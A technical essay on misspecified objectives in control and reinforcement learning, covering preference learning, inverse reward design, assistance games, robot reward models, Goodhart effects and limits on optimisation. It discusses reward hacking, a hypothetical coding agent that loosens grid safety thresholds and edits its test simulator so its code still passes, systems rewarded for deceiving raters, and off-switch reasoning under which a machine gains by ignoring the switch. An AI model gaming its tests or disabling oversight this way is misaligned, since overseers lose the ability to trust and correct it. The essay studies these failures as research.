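All these methods learn from the real cost of what happened, so they need a way to calculate it. Marchetti and colleagues assume that the cost is a known function of the settings and the measured outputs. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that replace much of a model with live measurements of a power grid or communication network. These methods also require a cost function that engineers can specify and evaluate.

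The correction therefore improves performance on the specified objective but does not help if that objective is wrong. Suppose the specified temperature is 24 °C, but people in the room want 21 °C, and the model still assumes 2 °C per unit. Learning from the measured distance to 24 °C would produce the target 48 − x. The controller would then reach 24 °C in one step from any temperature, so the learning method would have worked perfectly, but the room would be 3 °C too warm.

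The same applies to what Jain and colleagues call the true cost, a formula covering speed, collisions and position on the road. The search changes the planning cost but uses the same fixed formula to measure success.

### Can a changed model offset a wrong objective?

Sometimes it can. Suppose the target is fixed at 24 °C, people want 21 °C, and the model is correct. An engineer could make the model predict x + u + 3 instead of x + u, which is 3 °C too high. The controller would then deliver 21 − x units of heat from any temperature x, and the room would reach 21 °C.

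This works because the target is a temperature, and the model determines which temperature the planner expects. A model can affect a score only through the states it predicts. If the reward depends only on the action, as in the earlier example of rewarding the planner for keeping the heater off, no change to the model can reverse the choice. Changing the model can also fail when the reward depends partly on the state. Suppose the wrong action immediately earns 5 points more than the right one, γ is 0.9, and the values of any two states differ by at most 4 points under any model. Predicted future value can then favor the right action by at most 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, so the planner will still choose the wrong one.

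A planning cost is less restricted than a model because it can assign any number to any state-action pair. This is why Gros and Zanon can correct for a wide range of wrong models by changing the cost, while no equally general theorem exists for correcting a wrong cost by changing the model.

Deliberately biasing a model also makes it unreliable for other uses. For example, if the temperature must not exceed 22 °C, a controller with the biased model would stop heating at 19 °C, because the model would predict 22 °C. Routine refitting would also remove the bias, since every new measurement is evidence against it.

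Good behaviour does not show whether the model or the cost is right. In an example from Zanon and colleagues with a linear model and a quadratic terminal cost, halving every predicted state and multiplying the terminal cost by four leaves every action's score unchanged, because 4(ŝ/2)² = ŝ². A learning method that uses only those scores cannot distinguish the true model from the halved one.

The two repaired rooms show why an engineer should not infer from a repair which component was wrong. In one room the engineer changed a correct target to 42 − x to compensate for a wrong model, and in the other the engineer biased a correct model to compensate for a wrong target. In each case the engineer adjusted the component that was easier to change. Starting from 18 °C, both controllers have a target of 24 °C, deliver 3 units of heat and predict 24 °C, but the measured temperature is 21 °C.

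## What information corrects a wrong objective?

In case B of the heated room, where the target is 24 °C, only the people who want 21 °C can provide evidence that the target is wrong. They might compare two rooms, adjust the heating by hand, write down a target, or stop the controller partway. A learning method can infer the intended objective from any of these, but it has to assume something about how people choose, act or write. If that assumption is wrong, more data of the same kind will usually reduce uncertainty about the learned objective without correcting it.

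### Comparisons

Someone who cannot say how many points a degree of warmth is worth can usually say which of two rooms is more comfortable. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such answers into a reward function. It gives the chance that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is an outcome's total reward. Training adjusts R to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The formula has the same form as the one RENEW uses for judgements of physical realism, with rewards in place of log-probabilities.

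Suppose R starts as the wrong objective from case B, which is the negative of the number of degrees from 24 °C. A room at 21 °C then scores −3 and a room at 24 °C scores 0, so the model predicts only a 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%, chance that a person prefers the cooler room. If nine people in ten actually prefer the cooler room, the best fit sets R(21) − R(24) to log 9, or about 2.2. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change the model's predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

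A single comparison only narrows the range of possible targets. Suppose a person's discomfort grows equally on both sides of an ideal temperature. If they prefer 21 °C to 24 °C, their ideal is below 22.5 °C. If they also prefer 21 °C to 20 °C, it is above 20.5 °C. If the two rooms in each comparison always have the same humidity, the answers give no information about the person's humidity preference, however many comparisons they make.

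The model also treats disagreement as random noise, but a nine-to-one split could mean either that everybody mildly prefers 21 °C and occasionally slips, or that one person in ten wants 24 °C. Systematic bias is worse, because asking more people with the same bias would only confirm the error. Raters who have just come in from the snow, for example, may choose 24 °C every time. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can also be fooled into approving unhelpful actions, in which case training rewards a system for deceiving them.

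Recent work in robotics gets most of its comparisons without asking people to judge them. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and built the pairs of videos automatically. It ranks a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a normal video above the same video played partly backwards. One part of the network learns to pick the better video in each pair. Another estimates progress from 0 to 1 in a single video, and this estimate can serve as the reward.

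The comparisons improved the reward considerably. In scenes from outside the training data, a rank correlation between final rewards and the true quality of attempts rose from 0.31 with progress labels alone to 0.54 with comparisons, and to 0.64 when the comparisons included failed attempts. On a real robot arm, 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer's rewards raised success on one task from 20% to 85%. Success reached 55% with the smaller of two versions of RoboReward, an earlier reward model. *RoboReward* (2026) had ranked the larger version first of 22 models on its own benchmark, but the smaller version, used on the arm, often gave the maximum score for handling the wrong object. It produced 45 false successes during training, compared with none for Robometer.

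Most of these automatic pairs depend on whether the robot did the task, so they probably say little about how gently it did it.

### Demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function, R, from behaviour. A common version assumes that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to exp(R), so they usually choose well and sometimes make mistakes. The method starts with a guess at R, uses a dynamics model to work out which behaviour would score well under it, and adjusts R until the demonstrations are probable relative to the alternatives.

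Inferring a person's goal from an action requires a dynamics model to predict the action's result. Suppose a visitor to the heated room delivers 3 units of heat at 18 °C and 1 unit at 20 °C. The correct model, in which a unit adds 1 °C, predicts that both actions lead to 21 °C. Under the wrong model from case A, in which a unit adds 2 °C, the visitor seems to want 24 °C the first time and 22 °C the second. Correcting the dynamics model would correct the inferred objective here, but the method would still need the visitor's actions.

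The visitor's model can also be wrong. A visitor who wants 21 °C and believes that each unit adds 2 °C will deliver 1.5 units at 18 °C. If each unit actually adds 1 °C, a learner that knows this will infer a target of 19.5 °C. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the method assumes the demonstrated behaviour is approximately optimal.

Even perfect demonstrations can be ambiguous. If the heater cannot warm the room beyond 21 °C, a visitor who leaves it at full power might want 21 °C or 30 °C. Seeing the same visitor stop at 21 °C in a house with a stronger heater would show that they want 21 °C. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites proofs that demonstrations under several different dynamics can, under certain conditions, identify the reward up to a constant.

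Many current robot reward models use demonstrations more crudely, labeling each frame of a successful video with the fraction of the video that has passed. This assumes that every second brings the goal closer. Researchers then often test a reward model by checking whether its scores rise over time in successful videos. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test proves little, because an experimental control that used only elapsed time got a perfect score.

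Successful demonstrations also contain few examples of what people dislike. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared how three reward models and people ranked real robot attempts. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would get 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three models still predicted high rewards. Showing one of the models videos of real failures improved its agreement with people. Such videos are scarce because failures cost money to collect and researchers often filter them out of datasets.

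### The written reward

The reward function a designer writes is evidence about the one they intended. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind, and that these rewards may be weak evidence of what they want in other situations.

In their setting, the reward for a route is w · φ. The vector φ counts features of the route, such as the squares of grass it crosses, and w gives each feature a weight. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average counts that a robot following w̃ would produce in the situations the designer had in mind. The probability that the designer really wanted w is then

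P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, using each reward's own counts. A candidate w therefore becomes more probable if the written reward produces behaviour that scores highly under w compared with the behaviour the other rewards would produce.

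The test was a grid world called Lavaland. The designer had maps of dirt and grass in mind and wrote a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. No route on the original maps crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and the weight on lava has no effect on either. The written reward therefore doesn't change the robot's uncertainty about lava.

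The robot also has to plan with that uncertainty in mind. Suppose the weight on a lava square is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across one such square saves 4 points. The lava weight averages zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case over a sample of plausible weights. The worst case for the shortcut is a loss of 6 points, so this robot goes around the lava.

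In the simplest maps, this robot reliably avoided the lava, while one that took the written reward literally could drive through it. It also did well when it had no lava detector, only 50 noisy sensor readings per square, and the designer had fitted the reward to examples of dirt, grass and targets. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of those three types. The written reward was then no longer a simple weighted sum of the readings, so it was harder to work out which other rewards were plausible.

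A robot that plans for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as an unfamiliar hazard. The candidate rewards also have to include one close to the intended reward, and the method assumes that the designer's mistakes are not systematic. In case B, someone wrote 24 °C for the same room the controller is in, so inverse reward design would treat this as good evidence that people there want about 24 °C. A smaller β would weaken the evidence, but nothing in the calculation would point to 21 °C.

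Designers can supply some of the missing information by writing more rewards or revising the ones they have. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about the intended objective. A 2021 method by He and Dragan searches for an environment in which the written reward fails, so that the designer can revise the reward.

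### Corrections and the off switch

When someone opened a window in case B, the controller treated the cooler air as a disturbance and delivered more heat. In an *assistance game*, the controller would treat the open window as evidence about the objective. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's, and θ represents the goal. The person knows θ, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it, which it updates by watching what the person does.

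Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to targets of 21 °C and 24 °C. The room passes 22 °C and someone opens a window. If people who want 21 °C would do this 60% of the time and people who want 24 °C only 5% of the time, the probability that the target is 21 °C rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.05), or about 92%.

The same reasoning applies to an off switch. Suppose an action is worth +4 to the person with 60% probability and −5 with 40% probability, so that acting regardless is worth 0.4 on average. If the machine first gives the person a chance to switch it off, and the person does so whenever the action would be harmful, the average rises to 2.4. The machine therefore does better by its own reward function if it leaves the switch working. That advantage disappears if the machine is certain that the action is good, even if that certainty is mistaken. It also depends on the person's judgement.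 If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.2, and the machine would do better to ignore the switch.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for small problems with about 20 or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built one in Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a house but doesn't know which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the person has in mind. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

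PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing because an uncertain assistant makes many mistakes. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the rewards and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated person, it cut the number of building actions the person took from 200 to 158, while the share of the house they completed rose from 71% to 80%. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

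This method needs a model of people as well as a model of the environment. If people open windows for fresh air but the model treats this only as a way to cool down, the machine will learn the wrong temperature. The right goal must also be among the candidate goals. A machine whose candidates are all target temperatures cannot learn from being told that the air is too dry.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

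Corrections usually come after the machine has started to do something wrong. With a dynamics model, a method can ask about a mistake before anyone makes it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version ReQueST. It works as follows:

1. Collect data without any human labels, for example by taking random actions, and train a model of the environment.
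2. Use the model to construct imagined behaviour for a person to judge.
3. Have the person label each step good, neutral or unsafe, and train several copies of a reward model on the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied, then plan with the learned reward using MPC.

Step 2 looks for four kinds of behaviour: those on which the copies of the reward model disagree most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything already labelled. The high-reward examples show the person what a planner would try to do, so a loophole in the reward can come to light before the planner uses it. To construct an example τ, the method maximises

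J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well τ fits the kind of behaviour wanted, and p is its probability under the learned model. A larger λ makes the example more realistic and a smaller one lets it be stranger.

In one navigation task with a goal and a trap, the agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. Methods that queried only real training runs never learned that the trap was there, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to label every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game. But when the navigation agent started from the same place in training and testing, querying real runs worked at least as well.

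These results are dated and have two large gaps. First, a program that knew the true reward supplied every label, so the experiments did not test how well people would answer. Second, the most striking safety result came from the navigation task, which used a hand-written dynamics model instead of a learned one and set λ to zero, which allowed questions about any position on the map. In the racing game, where the model was learned, unrestricted examples were incomprehensible, and the best results came from examples that followed the model's predictions.

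An inaccurate model can also make a correct label misleading. If a video model generates a successful grasp when the real one would fail, as Jiang and colleagues' model did, a person will rightly label the video a success. ReQueST's reward model takes as input the action and the states before and after it, so it could learn from such a label to reward a movement that drops the object in reality. People also cannot object to what the model leaves out. If it doesn't predict humidity, they will approve a simulated room at 21 °C that would really be too dry. For decisions with consequences over many years, such as how to run a city's buses, Reddy and colleagues accept that people may not be able to judge the outcome at all.

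A dynamics model can be useful here even if it is only roughly accurate. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses one to compare two candidate policies under a frozen evaluator. This works as long as the evaluator still ranks the hacking policy lower. In a small box-moving game, a model trained on 50 episodes of random play was accurate enough for the method to avoid reward hacking.

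### Optimising a learned reward

Once a method has learned a reward, a planner or policy will search for whatever scores best under it. The damage from a flaw in the reward depends partly on how thorough that search is.

Choosing among a few options is the least demanding use of a reward model. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. For the best models, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, while random choice picked the most complete attempt in fewer than half. Judging attempts as they happened was much harder. None of the models reliably detected when a robot lost progress, and even those that reacted most often to an object in the wrong place missed at least half of such errors. None could report that the camera didn't show enough to judge.

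The same kind of choice arises in planning with world models, where the evidence is mixed. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used a world model called DreamZero to generate six possible futures at each step, and Robometer to pick one. When a robot had to put an ice cream on a pink plate among plates of other colours, success rose from 20% to 70%, though in only ten trials. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 other scoring rules with a different model on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. The best rule raised success from 65.9% to 66.8%, which could well be chance.

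Part of the reason is that the choice of action often made no difference. Yuan and colleagues executed 16 candidate actions from each of 48 saved moments, and in 42 of them either all the candidates led to success or none did. Choosing perfectly would have raised success from 68.9% to 79.2%, but the scoring rules they tested recovered little of that gain. DreamZero's usual mistake was to choose the wrong plate, which may be easier to see in an imagined video.

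Reinforcement learning searches much harder because it changes the policy itself over thousands of attempts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which the reward from a vision-language model kept rising during training, although the robot never completed the task. Checking whether the robot completes the task easily reveals this failure, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that this check misses.

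The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on Robometer's reward in simulation raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. The table shows how the policies performed on a real robot, with 120 trials per policy.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer (%) | Failed and opened the wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
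| Before training | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the simulator's record of success | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Trained on repaired Robometer | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Robometer avoided RoboReward's wrong-object mistakes in one experiment but made the same kind of mistake in another. The instruction named the right drawer, so this mistake is a planning-cost error, and the simulator's record of success could correct it.

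By a standard result, if training maximises reward while penalising changes to the original policy, the best new policy scales the probability of each course of action in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Before training, 17.2% of simulated attempts succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14.1% opened the wrong drawer, with an average of 0.61. The remaining 68.7% mostly made no progress and averaged about 0.18. As a rough illustration, if every attempt received its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to 23%, while the other failures would fall to 47%. Wrong-drawer attempts become more common along with successes because they score almost as high, and both score far above the rest.

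This also explains why the results of an ordinary accuracy test looked fine. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to tell from successes. When the failures were limited to wrong-drawer attempts, the success scored higher 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a test to run before training. They let the original policy make a few hundred attempts, label each outcome, and check whether wrong-object attempts score above the attempts they would replace. The test was right in all nine of their studies, and they made the prediction in advance in seven. In one block-stacking task, it correctly flagged one of three arrangements, in which training raised the share of wrong blocks stacked from 20% to 69%. Outside a simulator, a person has to label the attempts, and someone must already have thought of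 the wrong-object error.

This repair needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, renders the images again, and scores them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, so the policy stops learning to do it. But the same step would also set a knocked-over glass upright before the scene was scored, so the repaired reward cannot penalise a robot for breaking things on its way to the right drawer.

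## Can a better model make a wrong objective do more harm?

A controller can act well because two of its errors cancel. In the heated room, one engineer changed the target from 21 °C to 42 − x, where x is the current temperature, to make up for a model that predicted twice the heater's true effect. Suppose a second engineer corrects the model but leaves the target at 42 − x. The controller then delivers 42 − 2x units of heat, which takes the room to 42 − x in one step.

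| Step | Start (°C) | Target (°C) | Heat | Predicted (°C) | Observed (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 24 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | −6 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 24 | 6 | 24 | 24 |

If the device can cool as well as heat, the room swings between 18 °C and 24 °C indefinitely. Every prediction is now exact, so nobody can detect the problem from the residuals. But the people in the room were better off with the wrong model. The second engineer should have restored the old target at the same time.

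The specified objective in that room was still 21 °C, so the remaining fault was planning-cost error. Correcting a model can also expose a fault in the specified objective. Take the room that leaks 0.5 °C per step, with a model that leaves out the leak and assumes 2 °C per unit. The room settles 1 °C below any target. A corrected model removes the shortfall:

| Target (°C) | Settles at, wrong model (°C) | Settles at, corrected model (°C) |
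|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 | 21 |
| 21.5 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| 24 | 23 | 24 |

People want the room to be 21 °C, so correcting the model makes it more comfortable if the target is below 21.5 °C and less comfortable if the target is above that.

The wrong model limits the damage here only by luck, so nobody could rely on a bad model for safety. If the model had included a leak that the room did not have, the controller would have overshot the 24 °C target by half a degree, and correcting the model would have helped. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a wrong model can also rank policies in the wrong order even when the reward is right.

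A better model can do more harm when it lets the agent find a strategy it would otherwise have missed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of outages, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes, which leaves the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that knew nothing about the link between thresholds and outages would be unlikely to find this strategy, and one that acted at random would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

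### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a wrong reward. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine wrong rewards of three kinds:

- *Misweighting* gives the right concerns the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little.
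- *Ontological* errors measure a concern by the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- *Scope* errors measure the right quantity over too small an area, such as speed only near a junction.

The main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural networks, which varied by two to four orders of magnitude. Larger networks generally earned more of the specified reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size.

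The sudden drops came with changes in behaviour. One traffic task rewarded average speed instead of short commutes, as in the simulation described earlier. Smaller networks let an autonomous car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Tests of the smaller networks would have given little warning of this change.

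The COVID simulation came closest to measuring the effect of an agent's knowledge of its world. The agent saw test results but not the true number of infections, so more random testing gave it better information about the epidemic. Its specified reward left out the political cost of restrictions. As testing increased, the specified reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

Some of these results depend on which reward the researchers called true. In Pan and colleagues' diabetes task, the true objective was a low expected cost for a poorer patient, and the wrong reward measured only the risk to health. Larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same task in their work on correlated proxies, with health as the true objective and the cost of insulin as the wrong one.

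### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Optimising a partly correct reward often improves true performance at first, but can then reduce it. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits to each state-action pair, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Optimising a reward moves the point through this solid in the direction that increases the reward fastest until it hits a face, then along that face.

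The same thing happens to a walker standing in a square field, 100 metres from each fence. The walker's employer gains 2 points for each metre the walker goes east and loses 1 for each metre north. The instructions mistakenly award a point for each metre north instead of subtracting one, and the walker follows them as directly as possible.

| Position | Specified score | True score |
|---|---|---|
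| Centre of the field | 0 | 0 |
| East fence, 50 m north of the centre line | 250 | 150 |
| North-east corner | 300 | 100 |

The gain from walking east outweighs the loss from walking north until the fence, where the gain stops but the loss continues. This change from net gain to net loss is less likely when the angle between the specified and true directions is smaller.

The plant's dynamics determine how often a policy can visit each state and take each action. A planner with a wrong model misjudges these limits and may never reach the policy that scores best on the misspecified objective. Karwowski and colleagues gave their agents the exact dynamics and varied how strongly each policy favoured the actions that scored best on a proxy reward. As this preference strengthened, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 tests in small random environments.

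The fences also limit the walker's loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when there is no such limit. In their theory, people value several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the specified objective leaves out at least one attribute. In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Limited attention keeps the sum of the squares of these four quantities to at most 100.

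Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The specified objective includes only revenue and engagement. As these rise and the other two fall, the total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at 0, revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

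In general, optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes the total value below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be compact. Diminishing returns to every attribute ensure this, given some technical assumptions. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the example above, the omitted attribute could not fall below zero, so the loss was limited.

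The theorem also assumes that the machine eventually gets as close as possible to the highest specified score. A planner with a poor model may never get that close, so improving its model could make the theorem apply.

### Changing only the model

None of these studies varies the accuracy of a dynamics model. Pan and colleagues' agents learned policies directly, without one. A direct test would keep the wrong reward, the planner and the search effort the same and improve only the model. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears designed to do this.

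The closest evidence comes from Bakshi and Bose's *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026). They trained reward models on comparisons between short recordings, then used those models to plan. Their planner starts from a policy that copies recorded behaviour, samples 256 variations on the policy's plan, and scores each one over 20 steps. It then executes the first action of a weighted average of the plans. Harder search puts more weight on the highest-scoring plans.

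Most of the tests used the exact simulator for planning, but some used a model learned from data. The table compares the true returns from the two kinds of test, all run with hard search.

| Task and reward used for planning | Learned model | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer, true reward | 1,013 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, learned reward | 650 | 504 |
| Half-cheetah, true reward | 688 | 980 |
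| Half-cheetah, learned reward | 255 | 262 |

With the true reward, the exact simulator did better than the learned model on both tasks, but with the learned reward it did worse on the drawer and about the same on the half-cheetah. This is consistent with a wrong reward wasting or reversing the benefit of a better model, but it is only a hint. Bakshi and Bose do not make this comparison themselves, and the figure of 504 has a standard error of 74. They also do not say how many comparisons trained the reward used with the learned drawer model, so it may differ from the reward used with the exact simulator.

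Bakshi and Bose have much stronger evidence about search effort. With the exact simulator and a reward learned from 300 human comparisons, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs. Hard search never opened it, although the copied policy succeeded every time without any search. Under hard search, the arm pulled at a point about 10 cm short of the handle. When the person gave a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The problem came from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose supplied the true order for every pair, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.

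They also derive exactly when more search begins to hurt. Let Ĵ be the learned return of a plan and J its true return. Suppose the planner picks each plan with probability proportional to exp(ηĴ), so that a larger η means harder search. Then

d E[J] / dη = Cov(J, Ĵ)

where both the average and the covariance are over the plans as the planner currently weights them. More search helps only while, among the plans the planner already favours, those with higher scores still tend to be truly better. Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this. One drawer reward ranked 88% of unseen pairs correctly but had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return on the planner's own plans.

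### When accuracy helps

In many cases in the same experiments, more optimisation did no harm. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine wrong rewards did not lower the true reward. In one Riverraid task, the agent was rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks usually flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. In more than 80% of Karwowski and colleagues' tests, the true reward did not fall from an earlier peak. When Bakshi and Bose's robot had to open a window, the return rose from 295 without search to at least 375 with hard search, even though the reward was learned.

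Optimisation does not exploit every error in a reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, a common method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If an error gives an output a lower score than the policy's initial average, training will generally not make that output more common, so the error usually does no harm unless the output was one of the best. Overrated outcomes are more dangerous. In Luo and colleagues' cabinet experiment, Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one, and training made that mistake more common.

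A better model can also help people spot a bad plan when they judge imagined behaviour, as in ReQueST. An accurate traffic model would show the car stuck on the ramp, while a poor one might show it merging normally. The effect of a better model therefore depends partly on whether people review its predictions. More accurate predictions help the planner find whatever scores best, including loopholes, but reviewers may catch a loophole in time.

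### Limits on optimisation

If the reward may be wrong, engineers can limit how far the controller pursues it. One way is to keep its behaviour close to a base policy, the ordinary behaviour against which Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking. They prove a guarantee for this approach when the specified and true rewards have a correlation of r under that policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [specified gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

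Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward. χ² measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. If the new policy does only half of what the base policy does, but twice as often, χ² is 1. If it does only a twentieth, but twenty times as often, χ² is 19.

Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a specified gain of 0.8 and a χ² of 1 has a true gain of at least 0.25. For a policy with a specified gain of 2 and a χ² of 19, this lower bound falls to −0.77, so the policy could be worse than the base policy despite its higher specified gain. The method therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the specified reward. The table gives the true reward for three of the tasks tested, and numbers closer to zero are better.

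| Task | Base policy | Wrong reward, no penalty | Wrong reward with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain in all three tasks. It recovered more than 80% of the possible improvement in the traffic and blood sugar tasks but only about 11% in the pandemic task. These results use the best penalty strength for each task, and finding it requires measuring the true reward.

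Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty is based on the states the policy visits. In the blood-sugar task, penalising only differences in actions gave no improvement over the base policy, because slightly less insulin at each step adds up to very different glucose levels. A planner using the state-based penalty would have to predict which states its plans would reach, so it would need an accurate model to calculate the penalty.

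Another option is to stop optimising early. Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the specified and true rewards. The controller stops when the specified reward gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the largest possible gain. For the walker, θ is about 53°, so the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24, or about 1.8 points per metre. Walking to the fence earns 2.24 points per metre and walking along it earns 1, so the walker stops at the fence with a true score of 150.

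This rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual reward would have kept rising. If the chosen θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

Bakshi and Bose limit the search itself. By the formula given earlier, independent random errors in the scores of 256 plans would make the chosen plan look about three standard deviations too good, or 16 in the worst case. Their method estimates the size of the error from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own plans, then searches only as hard as that estimate justifies. With perfectly ranked pairs, it succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate-sliding tasks. But its returns on these tasks were 6% and 14% lower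 than those of the copied policy without any search.

The rankings also worked better when they came from someone other than the person whose labels trained the reward, because a person who shares the reward's bias cannot reveal it. When one researcher ranked the pairs for a reward trained on their own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked them, it opened in all 10.

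All these limits depend on some knowledge of how wrong the objective is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance where optimisation becomes harmful, because nobody can write the true goal down mathematically, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. But not knowing the true goal also makes it hard to choose that limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves, under a mild condition, that even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences can be useful if optimisation is weak enough, but the proof doesn't establish how weak it must be.

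The paper also interprets early stopping and staying near a base policy as limits on what an agent learns about its environment, which would make them similar to keeping its model crude. But they are much safer than a crude model because they keep the agent's behaviour close to what people have already seen, whereas a crude model's errors can push it in any direction.

A short planning horizon rules out strategies that yield reward only after many steps. A better model may remove this limit too, because engineers can plan further ahead when they trust its predictions. Karwowski and colleagues found that short-sighted agents suffered smaller falls in true reward, but the correlation was only 0.07. Short-sighted agents also miss good long-term plans. *MONA* (2025) tries to avoid this drawback by training an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves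 future prospects. The agent gains nothing from a long strategy whose steps the overseer does not approve. It can still exploit a mistake in a single step, which *MONA* describes as easier to address.

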